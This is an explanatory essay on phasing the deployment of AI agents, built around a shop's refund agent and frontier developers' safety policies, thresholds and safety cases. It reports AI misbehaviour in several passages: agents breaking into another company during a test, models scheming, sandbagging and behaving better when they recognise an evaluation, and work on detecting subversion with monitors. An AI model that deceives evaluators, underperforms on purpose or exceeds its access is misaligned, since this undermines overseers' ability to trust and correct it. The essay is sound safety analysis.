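Most of the difficulty is in judging whether the risk is acceptable, and the framework leaves that to whatever risk assessment an organisation already uses. Two companies could therefore follow the same steps and give the same agent different levels.

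Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that repairs gaps in ExxonMobil's drilling data. When someone requests a repair, a supervisor agent calls one specialised agent to find the gaps, another to read the logs for the cause, and a third to start a repair job. Each specialised agent rates only C3, but the system as a whole rates C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates the agents that carry them out. A review that rated each agent separately would have missed the system's higher rating.

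The company runs the agent at A3, one level below its ceiling. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems rely on, or lower its quality without anyone noticing, so a person approves consequential actions and can intervene. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because staff can check the agent's output against an independent record, each specialised agent reasons for only three or four steps, and people can reverse the repairs. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because restoring the original data doesn't undo what other systems have already done with the bad data. A repair is fully reversible only if someone notices the problem quickly.

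A second ExxonMobil system advises engineers who run oil and gas wells. It rates C3 but runs at A2, so it only makes recommendations. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

The main advantage of separate ratings is that an organisation can change an agent's permissions without reassessing its capability. It can start the data agent at A2, move it to A3 once there is a better way to undo repairs, and return it to A2 if conditions change. A more capable model might raise the capability rating from C4 to C5, but the agent's permissions would stay the same.

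The ceiling makes less sense for simple software. The shop's policy gate can't reason, yet it approves small refunds without human approval, which is safe because engineers can test its rules exhaustively. A C1 rating would limit it to acting only when a person calls it.

The levels are also broader than the shop's phases. The refund agent rates about C3, which caps it at A3, but A3 covers both an agent that needs approval for every refund and one that pays small refunds without approval because the shop can recover them. The shop's riskiest step is moving from the first to the second.

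### Logging before permissions

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a sequence for introducing agents that write software at banks and other regulated firms. The paper sorts programming tasks into three tiers. In Tier 1, which covers functions such as credit approval, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and reviews the result before deployment. In Tier 2, which covers code that affects customers, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves its deployment. In Tier 3, which covers internal tools, code goes live if it passes automated checks, and the firm monitors it afterwards.

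The sequence has six steps.

1. Install logging and monitoring before any agent has permission to deploy code.
2. Run the program that assigns tiers in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect, and compare them with people's judgments.
3. Switch on Tier 3 for internal tools.
4. Switch on Tier 2 for code that affects customers.
5. Switch on Tier 1 for functions such as credit approval.
6. Move tasks between tiers as evidence accumulates.

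Logging comes before permissions because otherwise the agent's earliest mistakes would leave no record, and nobody could tell later whether its behaviour had changed. The order of the last three tiers is safe only if agents stay out of the riskier code until the step that covers it. A firm whose programmers already use agents on credit approval should switch on Tier 1 immediately, because otherwise the most dangerous code would be the last to get human review.

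Kang makes it harder to loosen oversight than to tighten it. Moving a kind of task to a lighter tier requires at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance department. A security incident, a new regulation or a wider scope moves it to a stricter tier at once. Twenty deployments are too few to reveal a rare fault, but the imbalance is sensible because a missing review could do far more harm than an hour spent on an unnecessary one.

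The program that assigns tiers has a flaw, which shows why firms should run it in shadow mode first. The published algorithm checks whether code directly affects customers before it checks for uncertainty or for links to functions such as credit approval. This order contradicts Kang's claims that raising a risk factor never reduces oversight and that uncertain cases go to the strictest tier. For example, an internal tool that connects directly to the credit system gets Tier 1, while a customer-facing feature with the same connection gets only Tier 2. Moving the two later checks ahead of the customer check would fix this.

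Kang estimates that a firm would keep about 91% of the speed it gains from unsupervised agents. This is the weighted average of three assumptions, that 70% of tasks run at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85% and 10% at 55%:

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 ≈ 0.91.

Kang has no data from real deployments. Zheng and colleagues describe real systems but give no error rates and no comparison with agents that got their permissions in another way. Both works are reasoned proposals, and neither includes a test of whether phasing prevents harm.

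### Four phases for the refund agent

The shop's plan borrows the shadow mode and the early logging. The figures are illustrative.

| Phase | Limits | Entry condition | Stop condition | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation only | The agent reads copies of all 2,000 daily cases and proposes refunds, but has no effect on any of them | The ledger records every proposal, and an engineer with the planner's access has failed to send an email or a payment | Any email or payment leaves the system, or a proposal is missing from the ledger | Head of engineering |
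| 2. Drafts for approval | 100 cases a day, with refunds up to $200; a clerk checks and submits every refund and sends every reply | Staff have explained each disagreement between the agent and the clerks in an agreed sample | A draft contains another customer's data, or a clerk approves a bad refund that the shop planted | Head of customer service |
| 3. Small refunds on 5% of cases | 100 cases a day, in office hours; the agent pays up to $50 without a clerk and replies from templates; the payment provider allows $5,000 a day | Staff attacks on the gate have produced no improper payment, and the shop has tested the switch that stops payments | A refund has no matching order or return scan, or the ledger and the provider's statement disagree | Finance director |
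| 4. Wider use | 500 cases a day, then 1,900, then nights, then refunds up to $200, one step at a time | The previous step met its conditions, and staff have attacked the gate again | As in phase 3, or improper refunds become more common than in the cases that clerks handle | Finance director |

Observation can cover every case because the clerks still make all the decisions. A program compares their refunds with the agent's proposals, and staff look into the differences, some of which will be the clerks' mistakes. But customers never see the agent's replies in this phase, so staff can't learn how customers would respond or what an attacker would try after a refusal.

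The second phase is useful only if the clerks read the drafts, so the shop plants a few bad refunds among the drafts. One clerk can carefully review 100 cases a day.

Between the second and third phases, the shop gives the agent more autonomy but keeps the volume the same. With the provider's limit of $5,000 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days can cost at most $15,000, even if the gate miscounts the cases.

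The shop should choose the 5% at random. If managers pick easy cases, the shop will learn only how the agent handles those. The choice should also depend on the order number, so that every email about an order gets the same treatment. If the shop made a new random choice for each email, an attacker who wrote 20 times about one order would have a 64% chance of reaching the agent at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

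Wider use happens in a series of small phases. The three-day exposure is $75,000 at 500 cases a day with a $50 cap, $285,000 at 1,900 cases a day with the same cap, and $1.14 million once the cap rises to $200. Because the last step could lose the most money, it comes after the agent has handled many small refunds at full volume. The shop could also skip that step and have a clerk review the large refunds indefinitely.

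Even in its widest phase, the plan leaves 100 cases a day with the clerks. Some dishonest customers will fool any system, so once volumes are high, the shop can't stop the agent every time it makes an improper refund. It can instead compare the agent's rate of improper refunds with the clerks' rate. Handling these cases also keeps a few people in practice at answering the email, so switching the agent off remains practical.

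Each owner can stop a phase alone but needs a second person's agreement to open the next one. The head of customer service, for example, would gain from faster replies, so they shouldn't be the only judge of whether the agent is ready. Deciding how many cases make an adequate sample is a separate, statistical problem.

### Phasing by what a model can do

Companies that build the most advanced models need phases that start earlier, because a model can do damage before it has customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test.

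OpenAI's safety reviews now separate three stages of a model's life: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. The company knows least about a model's behaviour during research, so it relies most on containment at that stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the containment. As a model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The shop's agent also has the least access when the staff know least about it.

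Staged release is older than these rules. In 2019, OpenAI was worried about misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it released the model in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI couldn't take any of them back. A few years later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

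Many companies have since adopted some version of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might gain and the safeguards the developer must have in place if it does. The thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons show how three policies differ.

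| Policy and threshold | What the model could do | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2: High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before deployment, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, version 2: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a threat from start to finish without human intervention | Safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model |
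| Anthropic, version 2.2: CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | The deployment and security standards set for that threshold |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: CBRN-4 | Substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | The standards set for that threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0: CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Measures to reduce the risk |

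A threshold based on how much a model helps someone needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model only with the one before it. If every new model raised a novice's chance of success by three percentage points, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would add 30 points.

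The policies also differ in when a threshold applies. The critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies while a model is in development. This is necessary if the model itself might attack other computers, because a rule that applied only at release would not cover a break-in during testing.

The Anthropic thresholds in the table are no longer current. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, which relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports and drops the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate.

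### How a threshold worked for Astra

OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example of a threshold taking effect. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It treated that uncertainty as enough to require stronger safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already monitored training and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools, and it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Work with Astra also had to meet the company's strictest security requirements, and many research jobs stayed on hold until staff had moved them to safer systems. The monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

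On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the stronger safeguards by 25 days. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the precaution would have needlessly slowed the company's research for a few weeks.

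In August, OpenAI also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the current *Preparedness Framework*, and would change the framework to cover training and deployment together. It has since announced new requirements in separate posts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, as a step towards safety cases. It also says the company is working on a framework for these practices.

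A revision would also have to cover models more capable than Astra. The *Preparedness Framework* has no cyber threshold above critical, so a much stronger successor wouldn't trigger anything new. Version 1 had four levels (low, medium, high and critical), and version 2 kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels had no practical effect, but argues that they helped people think about a model's danger on a continuous scale. Extra levels would now be more useful at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

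The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem by requiring the companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and a similar Californian law, has three tiers for cyber risk. The top tier describes almost exactly what OpenAI says Astra can do, so the company would need to add a fourth to have one that Astra has not reached.

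### Fixed thresholds and judgment

One reason to fix thresholds before a model exists is that nobody yet knows how much money a delay would cost, so a company can think more clearly about which capabilities would justify one. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, add that setting tiers in advance forces companies to identify their risks and plan responses. It also lets the public see how much risk society is accepting.

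Caputo and colleagues would base tiers on expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. This is closer to what people care about than capability is, because a dangerous model behind strong safeguards may do little harm. But expected harm is much harder to estimate than capability, which a developer can test. Suppose a misuse would cause $1 billion of damage, and experts put its annual probability anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The expected harm then lies between $10,000 and $1 million a year, a range wide enough to cover several tiers.

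The main argument for judgment is that testing is unreliable. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. But a low score shows only the least that a model can do, because better tools or prompts might get more out of it. Nor does a high score prove that the model could cause the harm in practice. OpenAI therefore makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" from the test results, expert opinion and outside evaluations. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, it has no settled tiers and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. Microsoft similarly argues in its own policy that qualitative thresholds give it useful flexibility while the science is still developing.

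Judgment also lets a company respond to a danger that nobody listed. The drawback is that the judges are employees of a company that wants to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the framework says almost nothing about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so doesn't commit it to much. The objection is strong, because even with a fixed capability threshold, a rule that requires adequate safeguards is vague if the company alone decides what is adequate.

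Differences between companies make this harder to check from outside. Caputo and colleagues say the variety of approaches encourages experimentation, but they also find that it prevents people from comparing developers or adding up the total risk. They call for a common standard, though the experts they convened only began to work one out.

OpenAI's proposal for agreed capability limits includes one possible ingredient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants to use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a common benchmark. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each correct piece of text in a passage of n pieces, then

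perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At a probability of 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and covers every subject. But comparing two companies' models would require passages that were in neither model's training data, and a correction if the models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Perplexity also doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model can complete, so developers might use it to decide when to run more tests, but it couldn't replace those tests.

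Fixed thresholds and judgment work best together if judgment can only add caution. A company would have to apply the promised safeguards once a model crossed a threshold, or once the company couldn't rule out that it had. Staff could require more safeguards at any time, but only an outside reviewer could relax the promised ones. A badly chosen threshold would sometimes delay a harmless model, and the reviewer would need enough access to judge the case. In the shop's plan, the finance director can likewise stop phase 3 on a hunch but needs more than that to open phase 4.

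## Judging whether the evidence allows the next phase

Before opening phase 4, the finance director needs to know how often the agent makes improper payments. A month without one is encouraging, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is. In this calculation, a failure is a refund that the shop's own records showed to be improper, such as one with no matching order or return scan. Refunds to customers who lied convincingly don't count.

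### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent fails in a proportion p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that n cases in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the shop sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The shop needs 2,995 cases in a row without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a run that long would have at most a 5% chance of containing no failures. The chance that the agent is good enough also depends on what the shop had reason to believe beforehand, so this result alone doesn't make it 95%.

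| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day | Time at 2,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days | A few hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 300 days | 15 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 82 years | 1,500 days |

The shop could not reach the last row even at full volume. It would have to run the same agent for about four years without a failure, and would almost certainly replace the language model before then.

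A single failure raises the number of cases needed. The shop now has to solve

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

which gives about 4,740 cases for a rate below 1 in 1,000. With two failures, the number is about 6,300.

The shop should decide how many failures to allow before the test starts. If it plans for 2,995 clean cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740, an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Restarting the count after every failure is worse, because such an agent will eventually produce a long enough clean run by luck.

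A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 5,000 cases has a 55% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure, but a 75% chance of passing the longer test, which allows one. If the shop can stay in the current phase for another 18 days, the longer test is the better choice.

### Smaller losses need less evidence

How low the failure rate has to be depends on what a failure costs. If L is the largest possible loss from one failure and b is the average loss per case that the shop will accept, the failure rate must be no higher than b/L. The number of clean cases needed is therefore

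n ≈ 3L/b.

Suppose the shop accepts an average loss of five cents a case, or $5 a day at 100 cases. With a $50 cap on refunds, it needs about 3,000 clean cases. With a $200 cap, it needs 12,000. If the cap were only a sentence in the prompt and the payment credentials allowed transfers of $10,000, it would need 600,000, which would take more than 16 years at 100 cases a day. The shop doesn't need that much evidence if the gate and the payment provider enforce the cap.

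The same formula supports raising the volume before the cap in phase 4. Collecting 12,000 cases takes 120 days at 100 cases a day, but just over six days at 1,900. But the cases should resemble those the new cap will admit. If a fifth of refunds are for more than $50, the agent's proposals to the clerks would give the shop 380 relevant cases a day, and collecting 12,000 would take about 32 days.

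A cap on each refund limits the loss from one failure, but a single fault can cause many failures at once. When someone posts a working attack on a forum, the next 50 cases are no longer independent. The payment provider's daily limit then limits the combined loss.

Clean operation can't justify a phase in which one failure would be ruinous. Suppose the agent could publish the whole customer database, which would cost $10 million. At five cents a case, the shop would need 600 million clean cases, or more than 800 years at full volume. It should prevent the failure by limiting the agent to one customer's record at a time.

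For some dangers, developers can't find such a limit. Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Even a negligible probability then gives an infinite risk, which no number of clean cases could reduce to an acceptable level. British safety regulation requires organisations to make severe risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but lets them stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This principle helps to decide when to stop adding safeguards, but it doesn't establish that other people should have to bear the remaining risk.

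It also matters who bears the loss. thezvi considers some expected damage from AI training acceptable if the developer could easily pay for all of it and does, but sees unbounded damage as a very different situation. The shop loses its own money on a bad refund, but if a customer's address reaches a stranger, the customer bears most of the harm. The shop therefore shouldn't treat the two as interchangeable amounts in its budget.

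### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they detect only a proportion d, the observed failure rate is d × p, and the number of cases that must appear clean rises to about 3/(dp).

In phase 2, a clerk checks every draft. If the clerk catches 90% of the bad refunds that the shop plants, the shop needs about 3,330 apparently clean cases instead of 2,995. At 100 cases a day, that adds three or four days. If reviewers instead read only 5% of cases and recognise half of the failures among them, as in the earlier example of after-the-fact review, d is 0.025. The shop then needs about 120,000 cases, which takes 1,200 days.

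A low detection rate also makes a bad agent look good. If d is 0.025, an agent that fails once in 100 cases has about a 47% chance of finishing a month of 3,000 cases with no recorded failure. The shop should therefore check every case while volumes are small, even if the agent seems to be doing well.

### When old evidence stops counting

A clean record is evidence about cases like those it contains. When the next phase brings different cases, the shop has to work out which of its results still apply.

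New users can raise the failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose it fails once in 5,000 cases with long-standing customers and once in 200 with new ones, who describe their orders less clearly. If the shop opens the agent to new customers and they make up 20% of cases, the overall failure rate becomes

0.8 × 1/5,000 + 0.2 × 1/200 ≈ 1 in 860.

The shop may have shown that the old rate was below 1 in 1,000, but the new rate isn't. The shop would find the problem sooner by counting new customers' cases separately than by watching the total.

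A new tool lets the agent take actions it has never taken before. For example, a record of 3,000 clean refunds is no evidence of how the agent would handle a change of delivery address. The record may also become weaker evidence about refunds, because an attacker could now change an address and then claim that the parcel never arrived.

After an update to the language model, the shop has to restart its count of the planner's proposals. Because the gate and executor are separate from the planner, their tests remain valid if those components haven't changed. The shop can collect 3,000 proposals in a day and a half by running the new model on copies of all 2,000 daily cases, as in phase 1, but it can't observe customers' reactions this way.

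Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a refund that takes five steps fails about once in 2,000 cases, while an investigation that takes 200 steps fails about once in 50. The actual failure rate on long tasks may be higher, because a persistent agent can respond to an obstacle in ways it would never try in a short task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed.

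The assumption of a fixed failure rate doesn't hold for attacks. An ordinary customer's email is more or less a random draw, but an attacker looks for an email that works and then sends it again. The shop should therefore count attacks separately. If staff try 299 different attacks and none succeeds, they have some evidence that fewer than 1% of attacks like those would work. But an attacker can keep trying, and a skilled one might use a method the staff never thought of, so the shop also needs to limit what a successful attack could take, however good its tests are.

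### Models that recognise a test

Test results also fail to carry over when a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. One of the clearest demonstrations is a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Feakins and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of reducing a risk that developers can't eliminate.

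In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' chains of thought often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

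This could distort the shop's count. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real cases but recognises 90% of test cases as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 10,000, so it has a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 test cases without failing, while the shop thinks the chance is only 5%.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. This is useful, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low measured rate doesn't prove that the test results are sound. The shop can reduce this problem by mixing test emails with real ones, using realistic order numbers and the same delivery route. Its gate doesn't have this problem, because it is a fixed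 program that applies the same rules whether or not someone is testing it.

### Writing the argument down

Evidence can fail to apply for many reasons, so the shop needs to state why it thinks its evidence supports the next phase. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most capable AI models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

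A short safety case for phase 3, in which the agent pays refunds of up to $50 without a clerk, could have three claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds will cost at most $5 a day on average | With 100 cases a day and a $50 cap, this holds if the agent fails at most once in 1,000 cases | Ledger entries for 3,000 drafts in phase 2, with no failure found by the clerk |
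| A fault that nobody notices for three days will cost at most $15,000 | The payment provider refuses anything above $5,000 a day, even if the gate approves it | The log of a test in which staff tried to exceed the limit |
| The results of phase 2 apply to phase 3 | The model, the gate's rules and the mix of customers stay the same | Version records, and the code that selects 5% of orders at random |

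Setting out the argument makes its gaps easier to find. If the clerk caught only 90% of the planted refunds, 3,000 apparently clean drafts support a failure rate below 1 in 900 rather than 1 in 1,000. The average loss could then be as high as $5.56 a day, so the shop has to collect a few hundred more drafts or accept a slightly higher possible loss.

The third claim has a more serious gap. Once people learn that the agent pays small refunds without a clerk, dishonest customers may send more refund requests for $49. Opening phase 3 would then change the mix of customers, and no record from phase 2 could rule that out. The second claim would still hold, because it depends on the payment provider and not on how customers behave. The finance director could reasonably open phase 3 mainly on the basis of the second claim.

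### Cases written after the model is finished

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and update it until they retire the system. Most safety cases for frontier AI instead justify releasing a finished model, largely by showing that tests didn't find dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument.

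They also object to using evidence in place of argument. One published template for AI uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why those tests are enough. The shop would make the same mistake if it listed 3,000 clean drafts under the claim "the agent is safe". A safety case like that can become "paper safety", the term a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft used for a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what an organisation has already decided.

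A safety case also depends on how it defines harm. One influential framework for AI safety cases covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. A small failure in an early phase of deployment is often the best available warning of a large one later, so a developer who leaves small failures out of the case may discard that warning.

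Their alternative begins with a list of hazards. The developer tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces its probability or severity, and finally names someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Their example starts from the claim that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. For both, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

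The criticism is convincing about process, and the shop's plan partly follows the recommended method by gathering evidence in each phase instead of just before launch. But the comparison with aircraft engines is limited, because engineers can calculate how a turbine blade behaves under stress, while nobody can yet derive a language model's behaviour from its training. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI for similar reasons. Testing will therefore have to support more of the argument than it does in aviation. Their example is also a sketch and doesn't set a standard for how much evidence each claim needs.

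### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal addresses part of this criticism. It would require safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, so developers would have to make the argument during development. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that developers didn't anticipate.

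The documentation would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model during the run. According to the journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, once the training team has written its case, another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

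A written dissent is a good remedy for paper safety because the person writing it succeeds by finding faults. The shop could ask its accountant to write one, who would probably have spotted the gap in the third claim. Employees hold all the vetoes, so the vetoes have the same weakness as OpenAI's other internal reviews.

The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases alongside its safety reviews at each stage. That brings the company's process closer to what Feakins and colleagues recommend, but leaves open how strong the evidence has to be.

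thezvi thinks that full adoption of the guidelines would be a great improvement, yet doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is about relying on lists, which presumably can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. Another is that the guidelines don't count an attempt at misconduct as an incident if something prevents it. Counting attempts would also help with the statistics. If the shop's gate blocks 19 of every 20 improper proposals, a count of attempts would reveal a change in the planner about 20 times sooner than a count of bad payments.

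Outside assessors have begun to check some of OpenAI's evidence. In November 2026, the company signed agreements with four organisations, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess these claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting the company's safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not produce subversion.
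- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- A monitor could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claims depend on each other. The third, a record of internal use with no attempts, is informative only if monitors would have noticed an attempt, so it relies on the fourth. The second is weak if models recognise when they are being evaluated. The first is the most useful addition to a count of clean cases because it concerns how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

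### Adjusting authority as beliefs change

Counting clean cases gives a yes-or-no answer at the end of a phase. A Bayesian rule starts with a prior, a belief held before seeing the new evidence, and updates it as each case arrives. In the simplest version, the belief is about the agent's failure rate. If the shop starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it needs 2,994 clean cases to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is almost exactly the earlier answer, but the 95% is now the probability that the agent's failure rate is below that limit.

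A more favourable prior reduces the number of new clean cases the shop needs. If the shop counts 2,000 clean cases from the previous phase in full, it needs only about 1,000 more. If it gives them half weight because the customers are different, it needs about 2,000 more. The prior therefore depends on how well the shop assumes the earlier evidence carries over, and the shop should be able to defend that assumption in its safety case.

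Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a more elaborate rule that decides how much authority an AI system should have at each moment. It blends the AI's recommendation with one from a process that the organisation has validated independently:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

At α = 0 the AI has no influence, and at α = 1 it has full authority. For example, if an AI system recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund holds 45% in shares. Refund decisions are harder to blend, so the shop could instead treat α as the share of cases that the agent handles alone.

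The prior in this rule concerns the environment in which the organisation makes decisions, not the AI's failure rate. Suppose the shop considers two conditions, normal trading and a wave of fraud. Yesterday it thought that a wave had a 10% chance of being under way. From experience, it assumes that a wave starts on 5% of normal days and continues from one day to the next 80% of the time. Today's prior probability of a wave is therefore

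0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%.

The AI reads today's emails and gives a wave 60% and normal trading 40%. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the prior:

(0.6 × 0.125) / (0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.875) ≈ 17.6%.

The rule then sets α by weighing the expected benefit of the AI's advice against several penalties. One of them is α multiplied by a measure called Belief-at-Risk, which combines how uncertain the organisation is, how suddenly its beliefs have changed, and how bad the possible conditions would be. Uncertainty therefore adds nothing to this penalty when the AI has no authority, and adds more as its authority grows. The rule also accounts for how the current choice of α affects what the organisation can learn later.

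Dixon treats the AI's stated confidence as only one input and measures its reliability separately from past results. This safeguard is important because a model can state high confidence in a wrong answer. But the AI still supplies evidence for the updated belief, so someone could shift that belief by manipulating the emails the AI reads.

The prior also depends on the organisation having listed every relevant condition and knowing roughly how often one turns into another. If the shop gives a new kind of attack a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule will leave it at zero whatever the evidence. The rule is therefore more useful for responding to familiar dangers than for discovering new ones.

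Dixon reports that, in simulations, the rule scored higher than five simpler ones when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference process did better. The comparison was fair in that all the rules used the same beliefs and scoring formula, but Dixon's rule was designed to maximise that formula, which gave it an advantage over rules that weren't. Dixon also tested the rule on historical market data, a very different setting from one in which people try to defraud an agent.

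For the shop, this kind of rule is safer for reducing the agent's authority than for increasing it. If the chance of a fraud wave rises, the gate could immediately send more cases to the clerks. But if the gate also gave the agent more authority after every quiet week, an attacker could send honest claims for a month and wait for the limits to rise.

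## Holding, narrowing or reversing a phase

Reducing the agent's authority helps only if the shop can do it quickly. When a phase goes wrong, the shop can hold it by keeping the current limits and postponing the next step, narrow it by tightening one or more limits, or reverse it by returning to an earlier phase. All three become harder as staff and customers come to rely on the agent, so the shop has to prepare while it can still manage without the agent.

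### What a reversal needs

Reversing a phase requires a trigger set in advance, a person with the authority to act, credentials that someone can revoke, a working earlier version, and a way to undo completed actions. An organization would need all five to reverse the refund agent's deployment after it had handled 1,900 cases a day for a year.

| Requirement | What the shop should have | What it may have lost after a year |
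|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A daily number of improper refunds that stops automatic payments | The original number, if managers raised it after each false alarm |
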